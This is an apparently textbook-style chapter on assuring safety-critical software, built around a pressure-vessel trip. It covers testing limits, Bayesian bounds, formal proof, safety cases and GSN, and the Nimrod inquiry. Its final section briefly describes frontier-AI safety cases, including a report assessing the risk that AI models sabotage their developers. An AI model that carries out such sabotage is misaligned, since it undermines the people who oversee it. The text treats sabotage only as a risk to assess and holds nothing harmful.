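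Writing several versions of a program cannot correct faults in the specification they share. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple reactor protection program, and every fault that remained when the experimenters compared the versions came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. For the vessel, a second trip that measures temperature and closes a different valve would probably help more than a second program for the first trip. Canada's CANDU reactors have two diverse computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so they need no voter either.

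The dependence is hard to measure when the versions are reliable. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low.

### What testing can show

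Suppose the trip's program fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it handles n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and for a worse program the chance is smaller still. If it passes all n, the engineers can therefore claim that its failure probability is at most p with confidence

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A confidence of 99% means that a program with a failure probability above p would have failed the test at least 99% of the time. This requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be 0.01, so n is ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p), or about 4.6/p. The last column below assumes that each simulated excursion takes ten minutes.

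| Bound on p | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence | Test time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (the whole trip) | 2,300 | 16 days |
| 0.0004 (the program's remaining share) | 11,500 | 80 days |
| 0.0001 (top of the SIL 4 band) | 46,000 | 320 days |
| 0.00001 (bottom of the SIL 4 band) | 460,000 | 9 years |

It is therefore feasible to test the trip, at least on a simulator, since 2,300 excursions in the plant itself would take 11,500 years. The simulated demands must resemble real ones in kind and frequency, there must be a reliable way to decide whether each response was right, and the program must not change during the test. If the program fails and the programmers correct it, the count should start again, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

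For a system that operates continuously, the same reasoning gives a required failure-free test time of 4.6 divided by the failure rate. A rate of one failure in a billion hours, the usual figure for catastrophic failures in airliners, requires 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), also considered running many copies at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an expected 114 years before the first failure.

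They then examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that programmers have already found and removed. For one experimental program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. They concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software, whether or not it uses diverse versions.

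Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another t hours. Stronger claims need strong prior beliefs. They found that a good record with earlier products, diverse versions and proof all helped somewhat, but could not justify such beliefs at the required level, even in combination. They suggested designing plants and vehicles so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable.

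Readers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The two researchers denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, so doubts about the simulator and the judging of results mattered more than the number of tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting software reliability, while IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, where such testing takes longest.

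### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Later work asks how much an assessor can claim from a belief that is strong but incomplete. Say the assessor is 90% confident that the trip's program contains no fault at all, and has no idea how often it would fail if it did. The program then passes r demands. If u is the chance that a faulty program survives r demands, the probability that this one also survives the next r is

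(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

Nobody knows u, so the assessor takes the value that makes the result smallest. This worst case lies between a very unreliable program, which would have failed already, and a very reliable one, which is unlikely to fail later. It occurs at u ≈ 0.49 and gives a result of 0.974. The observer with no opinion could claim only 0.5 from the same test. Even for the next 10r demands, the worst case is 0.927.

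Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) uses a result of this kind by Strigini and Povyakalo to explain how aircraft certification can work without half a million years of testing. Flight tests support confidence in the first few months of operation with a small fleet, those months support confidence in the next few with a larger fleet, and so on. Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to assessors who divide their belief among several ranges of failure probability, and to programs that have already failed a few times.

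These bounds are conservative only within their model. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier findings that small departures from independence between demands can change the results significantly. They add in their 2026 paper that failure records that don't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The assessor also has to justify the initial 90%. Testing alone can't do that, because a program with a very rare fault can pass the same tests as one with none. Formal verification can contribute most here.

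### Three ways to prove something about a program

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or model has a stated property. Take 40 bar as the trip's limit. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, the central requirement is

G((pressure > 40 ∧ ¬bypass) → F shut).

G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or later". *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula with the same structure, in which every alarm eventually leads to a safe state. This structure is too weak for the vessel, because a valve that shuts an hour later satisfies it. The engineers need a version with a deadline, which replaces F with "within two seconds".

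**Model checking** explores every state a model can reach and looks for a sequence that violates the formula. Suppose the programmer makes the trip act only at the moment the reading crosses 40 bar. The model checker would return a counterexample: the operator switches the bypass on, the pressure rises to 42, and the operator switches the bypass off. The reading crossed the limit while the bypass was on, so the trip doesn't act and the valve stays open. A tester could easily miss this sequence. Model checking is difficult because there are so many states to explore. Even 30 on/off variables allow more than a billion combinations.

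**Refinement proof** starts from an abstract specification and adds detail in steps. At each step the developers prove that the more detailed version does nothing the previous one forbids. Suppose the sensor reports pressure as a whole-number count, 100 per bar, rounded down. The developers must prove that the code's condition holds whenever the pressure exceeds 40 bar. The proof fails if the condition is "count > 4,000", because 40.005 bar gives a count of exactly 4,000, but it succeeds if the condition is "count ≥ 4,000". The wrong scaling constant in the code would also make the proof fail, as long as the specification had the right one.

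**Abstract interpretation** runs the program on ranges of values instead of single values. If a count lies between 0 and 5,000 and the code multiplies it by 10, the result lies between 0 and 50,000. A 16-bit signed integer holds at most 32,767, so the analyser reports a possible overflow. Because the ranges include every value that can occur, a program without alarms is free of such errors. The ranges may also include values that can't occur, which can cause false alarms. This happens, for example, if the code multiplies only small counts but the analyser doesn't retain that restriction.

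Larger projects combine methods. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) check each requirement with a suitable tool, which may be a model checker for behaviour, a model checker for probabilities or a theorem prover. Their examples include a robot that removes screws and the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle.

### Proof in industry

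Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport developed its safety-critical software with the B method, which works by refinement. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, later reported that the project involved 115,000 lines of B, from which the developers obtained 86,000 lines of Ada, and 27,800 proofs. Software tools found about 92% of the proofs, and the rest took people around seven months of work. Behm and colleagues reported in 1999 that neither later testing nor the first period of operation had revealed an error in the proved software.

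Airbus used Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, on the primary flight control software of the A340. In 2003 Astrée analysed 132,000 lines of C in 1 hour and 20 minutes and proved that they contained no run-time errors, such as overflows or divisions by zero. This property is narrower than the one in Paris. For example, Astrée would not flag a trip that turns 45 bar into 38, because it causes no overflow.

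Analysts formally verified the software in the primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England after it was written. They used a tool called MALPAS to compare roughly 100,000 lines of code with their specifications, as Ward described at SAFECOMP 1993. Others compared the machine code in the memory chips with the source code to rule out compiler errors. Littlewood and Strigini give the target for the station's protection as 1 failure in 10 million demands, which would take 46 million failure-free tests to support. The station relied partly on a second protection system, which used magnetic logic without software, to reach that target.

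In aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. For example, they may prove that a piece of code meets its low-level requirements instead of testing it. Without those tests there is no structural coverage to measure, so they must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They still have to test the program on the actual computer.

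### Where proof stops

According to Rushby, a system is free of faults if four claims hold: the requirements match what the customer intends, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. Proof can establish the last two. If the engineers set the limit at 40 bar but the vessel can withstand only 35, a correct proof shows that the trip acts at 40 bar, which is too late. If the proof assumes that the sensor reads the pressure in the vessel, it no longer applies when the connection between them is blocked. Someone also has to judge whether the formula expresses the sentence it came from, which Murphy and colleagues leave to expert opinion.

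A proof about source code also does not cover the compiler that translates it or the processor that runs it, unless someone verifies those as well. Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs, which they traced to specifications, verification tools and assumptions about unverified parts. They found none in the verified protocols. This supports formal verification and shows where testers should look. The sample is small, though, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, the assessor's 90% remains largely a matter of judgement.

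### AI-written proofs and learned components

Proofs take so much work to write that they were long limited to small or very critical programs, but AI is removing much of that obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and had them write the program and its proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On a related task, adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures are best treated as a minimum.

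Engineers needn't trust the model that generated a proof, because a separate checker verifies each step, but they do have to read the specification. For the trip, a model might generate "if the pressure is above 40 and the valve is shut, the valve is shut", which any program satisfies. Yan and colleagues consider the accuracy of language models limited when translating requirements into temporal logic, and use fixed templates instead. As proofs become easier to produce, specification errors will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

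Some learned components are also hard to specify formally. If a small neural network decided when to shut the feed valve, an analyser could pass the range "40 to 60 bar" through its layers and prove that the network always chooses "shut" in that range. For a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, nobody can write down the equivalent property to prove, because there is no mathematical definition of the images that contain a pedestrian. Developers can prove narrower properties, such as that slight changes in brightness do not alter the network's answer for a given image.

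One response is to train networks with later verification in mind, the subject of *Formal Target Aware Training of Machine Learning Models*, by Valot and colleagues, in SafeComp's 2026 programme. Another is to leave the network unverified and verify a simpler monitor around it. This works well for the vessel, where a conventional trip that reads one pressure can guard a learned process controller. But a monitor for a self-driving car has to recognise danger in traffic, so it may need a learned component too.

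## Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The trip's engineers now have a fault tree, a hardware calculation, a record of simulated excursions and a proof about the code, but none of these shows by itself that the vessel is safe enough to operate. The engineers need a safety case to explain how the evidence fits together, in a form that others can check and dispute.

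*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. It spread in Britain partly because a government committee in the 1970s was dissatisfied with detailed safety rules. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the committee objected that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Under a safety case regime, the company that creates the risk has to make the safety argument, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Companies often have to write a safety case and also comply with a prescriptive standard. ISO 26262, for example, requires carmakers to write a safety case.

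### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bishop and Bloomfield set out the structure of a safety case in their SHIP paper, named after a European project that applied ideas about software faults to whole plants. A safety case contains claims about the system, such as "the trip fails on at most 1 demand in 500". Evidence supports each claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is sufficient. Bishop and Bloomfield require this argument to be convincing and valid. The evidence may be a smaller claim with its own argument, so the case forms a tree.

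Arguments can be deterministic, like a proof; probabilistic, like a fault tree calculation; or qualitative, like an appeal to compliance with the SIL 2 tables. An argument that mixes these types has to convert between them. For example, a proof that a program contains no faults enters a probability calculation as a failure rate of zero, and engineers must then account separately for the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong.

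Because any argument may contain a mistake, Bishop and Bloomfield recommend adding a second one that would be enough on its own and shares no assumptions with the first. They found this structure in a safety case for a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel. One argument was that the vessel would leak before it broke, so either periodic inspection would find the cracks or leak detectors would shut the reactor down in time. A separate argument was based on the record of similar vessels. A plant with two diverse protection systems needs only one argument for each, but a single system needs two. The vessel's trip has test results and a proof, but these are not fully separate because the engineers judged both against the same specification.

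Bishop and Bloomfield also want engineers to write the safety case while they design the system. The lower-level claims in the case begin as design targets, and evidence replaces them as the work proceeds. If engineers leave the case until the end, they may find that they cannot demonstrate the safety of the system they have built.

### Goal Structuring Notation

A long safety case written in prose is hard to follow, so researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw the argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements.

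| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller goals support a larger one |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that defines or limits a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy |

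Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of a GSN diagram. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions beneath it. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and attaches a context, assumption or justification to a goal or strategy. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

Here is a small argument for the vessel, with SupportedBy shown by indentation and the InContextOf elements in brackets:

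- Goal 1: The vessel ruptures at most 4 times in a million years. (Context: the hazard is pressure above 40 bar in this plant. Assumption: excursions happen once in five years on average.)
  - Strategy 1: Follow the fault tree for a rupture. (Assumption: the relief valve and the trip fail independently.)
    - Goal 2: The relief valve fails on at most 1 demand in 100.
      - Solution: records of similar valves
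    - Goal 3: The trip fails on at most 1 demand in 500.
      - Strategy 2: Treat hardware and program separately. (Justification: their shares, 0.0016 and 0.0004, add up to 0.002.)
        - Goal 4: Hardware failures contribute at most 0.0016.
          - Solution: failure rates and yearly test records
        - Goal 5: Program failures contribute at most 0.0004.
          - Solution: 11,500 simulated excursions without a failure
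          - Solution: proof that the code meets its specification

A reviewer who knows the plant should object to Strategy 2. The specification only requires the trip to act when the bypass is off, and one scenario found with STPA is that an operator forgets to switch it off after start-up. No goal covers this, and adding one is hard because the hardware and the program have already used up the whole 0.002. If the engineers fit three voting sensors, the hardware's share falls to about 0.0011, which frees roughly 0.0005 for the bypass. If excursions are equally likely at any time, that allows the bypass to be left on by mistake for about four hours a year.

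The same gap would exist in a prose report, but it is easier to find in a diagram this small. According to the standard, GSN documents an argument that somebody has asserted, but does not make the argument true.

### Reusable patterns

Many systems need similar arguments, and engineers used to copy them informally from one project to the next. At SAFECOMP 1997, Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* proposed documenting the common structures as safety case patterns. A pattern might contain the goal "hazard H is adequately controlled", which engineers repeat for every hazard in their log. Denney and Pai's *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, presented at SAFECOMP 2013, lists what else a pattern's description should include, such as when the pattern applies and what remains to be done after using it. The paper also defines patterns mathematically, so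 that software can fill one in from a table of requirements, hazards and evidence.

At SAFECOMP 2011, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, reported two trials of patterns for software. At each level of design, from the architecture down to the code, these patterns ask for evidence on four points:

- The software meets its safety requirements.
- The requirements suit that level and can be traced to the level above.
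- The design has introduced no hazardous errors.
- Engineers have assessed and dealt with hazardous failures.

The first trial concerned a prototype driverless ground vehicle from BAE Systems. One requirement was that the vehicle keep to its last good path when it lost its GPS signal. While filling in the pattern, the researchers noticed that the requirement did not identify what the software could do wrong, or even whether software or hardware was responsible. They rewrote it to describe how the software could contribute to a hazard by failing to plan a safe path when the signal is lost. These researchers had not used the patterns before and had little experience of safety cases.

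In the second trial, on an aircraft system, a safety monitor checked the main controller's critical outputs and blocked any that violated formally specified safety properties. The developers planned tests of the whole system, its modules and its smaller units, but the unit tests compared the code with the detailed design, and nobody had shown that the detailed design preserved the safety properties. The team found this gap early enough to plan for it. The developers also said that much of their usual effort went into general quality work that did not address any specific hazard.

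Both trials produced useful findings, but the people who created the patterns also judged them, and neither trial had a comparison group. An experienced reviewer might have found the same gaps without the patterns. Habli and colleagues note that very few people have reported reusing patterns, particularly between organisations.

### How confident should a reviewer be?

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims all being true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, that confidence could be as low as 0.50, because the ten doubts of 0.05 add up to 0.50 if no two claims are ever wrong together.

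This confidence differs from the failure probability in the claim, but it affects the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines them:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ the risk if it is correct and R₂ the risk if it is not. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument that the trip fails on 1 demand in 500, and expects it to fail on 1 in 10 if the argument is wrong. The risk is then 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0069, more than three times the limit. Most of this, 0.005, comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

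Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of the more elaborate methods that researchers have proposed for calculating confidence. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities and the probabilities that link them. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The last uses weighted averages. They found examples in which nine of the twelve gave implausible results. For two of the other three, they could not reproduce any worked example from the published papers.

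In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system has 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the method rated support for the overall safety claim at 0.801. When they changed the evidence on one hazard to strongly negative, the rating fell only to 0.765. They then counted 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence, and the rating dropped to 0.079. Another method scored a hazard log partly by whether a second person had checked it and whether records of the staff's competence existed, so a log could score very high even if those records showed that both engineers were incompetent.

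The only supporting evidence Graydon and Holloway found was one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey of 21 experts, and neither study established that the calculated confidence was accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should yet rely on such a figure to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a decision should never be based on a calculation alone. In their approach, called Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, and then look for defeaters, which are doubts or counter-arguments that would undermine a claim if they held. They calculate confidence only after completing both steps.

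For the vessel, one defeater would be "hardened product can block the relief valve and the sensor at the same time", which contradicts the assumption that they fail independently. Drawings and inspections showing that the two have separate connections would defeat this objection. Reviewers may also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. They may accept a remaining doubt only if its risk is negligible. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code analyser might be tolerable where a hundred are not.

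Bloomfield and Rushby earlier recommended the two calculations that gave 0.60 and 0.50. They now advise against using these calculations in general, because the results are always very low near the top of a large argument and hardly depend on its structure. Multiplication remains correct when each claim builds on the one before, but different pieces of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence. If testing leaves a doubt of 5% and an independent analysis leaves a doubt of 10%, the probability that both miss the same problem is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

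That result assumes the two kinds of evidence are independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply it by the reviewer's confidence that they are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the total is about 89.6%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, although an additional analysis should not make anyone less confident. Their formula for completely overlapping evidence takes the larger of the two values, which is 95% here, and this seems the better lower limit.

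These changes only partly answer Graydon and Holloway. In the example with 21 hazards, a reviewer would reject the claim about the badly controlled hazard before calculating anything. This deals with extreme cases, but it relies on the reviewer to notice the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their own formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. For example, the average of two claims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They consider this example contrived, since smaller parts would normally have less evidence each. They support their method with worked examples, so the experimental evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for is still missing.

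### Nimrod and the problem of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of that inquiry, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

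According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the manufacturer wrote the Nimrod safety case without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft, and few of them knew the case existed. About 40% of the risks were not properly closed or reduced, including the one that caused the fire. The design flaw was already decades old, and the safety case was the best opportunity to discover it. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned that their complexity gave people false comfort.

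Leveson, who developed STPA, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that this charge of confirmation bias echoes Haddon-Cave's findings. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), citing research to support the claim that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without such bias.

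Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, replied to Leveson the same year. He accepted that confirmation bias matters, but argued that this is why the British and Australian regimes rely on a capable regulator to challenge each case. Leveson had also written that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson pointed out that the paper gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. A 2003 review for the British regulator had found good support for the view that safety cases improved hazard identification, though some companies doubted that they were worth the cost. Wilkinson thought that Leveson had given this review too little space and Nimrod too much.

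Others doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs would not suffer from it just as badly. The 737 MAX suggests that they may, because Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond in time passed certification under prescriptive rules.

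Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found almost no research that tests this. The main study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews. Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison, and a company that adopts safety cases usually changes other things as well. Habli and colleagues add that safety cases use money and effort that could go to other safety work, so they should be compared with the alternatives. The researchers suggest studying how a safety case is supposed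 to help, for instance by checking whether writing one leads engineers to change a design, and the trials by Hawkins and colleagues provide tentative evidence that it can.

### Language models and frontier AI

Language models can now draft safety cases and look for weaknesses in them. In 2024 Gohar and colleagues used one to suggest defeaters for the assurance cases of two systems, and it produced known defeaters and plausible new ones. Odu and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in GSN patterns but misunderstood some of the relationships in them and fell short of human experts. Both models are now well behind the best available. Generating objections is probably the safer use because it works against confirmation bias. A model that writes fluent arguments on request could make it easier to produce another flawed safety case like Nimrod's.

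Safety cases have also spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024 researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and other organisations published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would review safety cases before releasing models that reach certain capability thresholds, and before some large internal deployments. The following month Anthropic published a pilot report, arguing in a similar style that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible.

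These arguments are harder to make than the one for the trip, which has a single safety function and a short list of hazards. A general-purpose model has neither, and an argument that it is incapable of harm no longer holds once it becomes capable enough to cause harm. In 2025 Habli and other safety engineers proposed that AI safety cases should examine the model in the setting where it is used, include ethical questions such as privacy and fairness, and build on established safety practice.

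Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Barrett and colleagues, who considered the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Because each step depends on the one before, multiplying the figures is the right method here, and it gives about 22%. Even if the developer were certain of the last two steps, overall confidence would only rise to 48%, so the developer would need to improve attack detection first.
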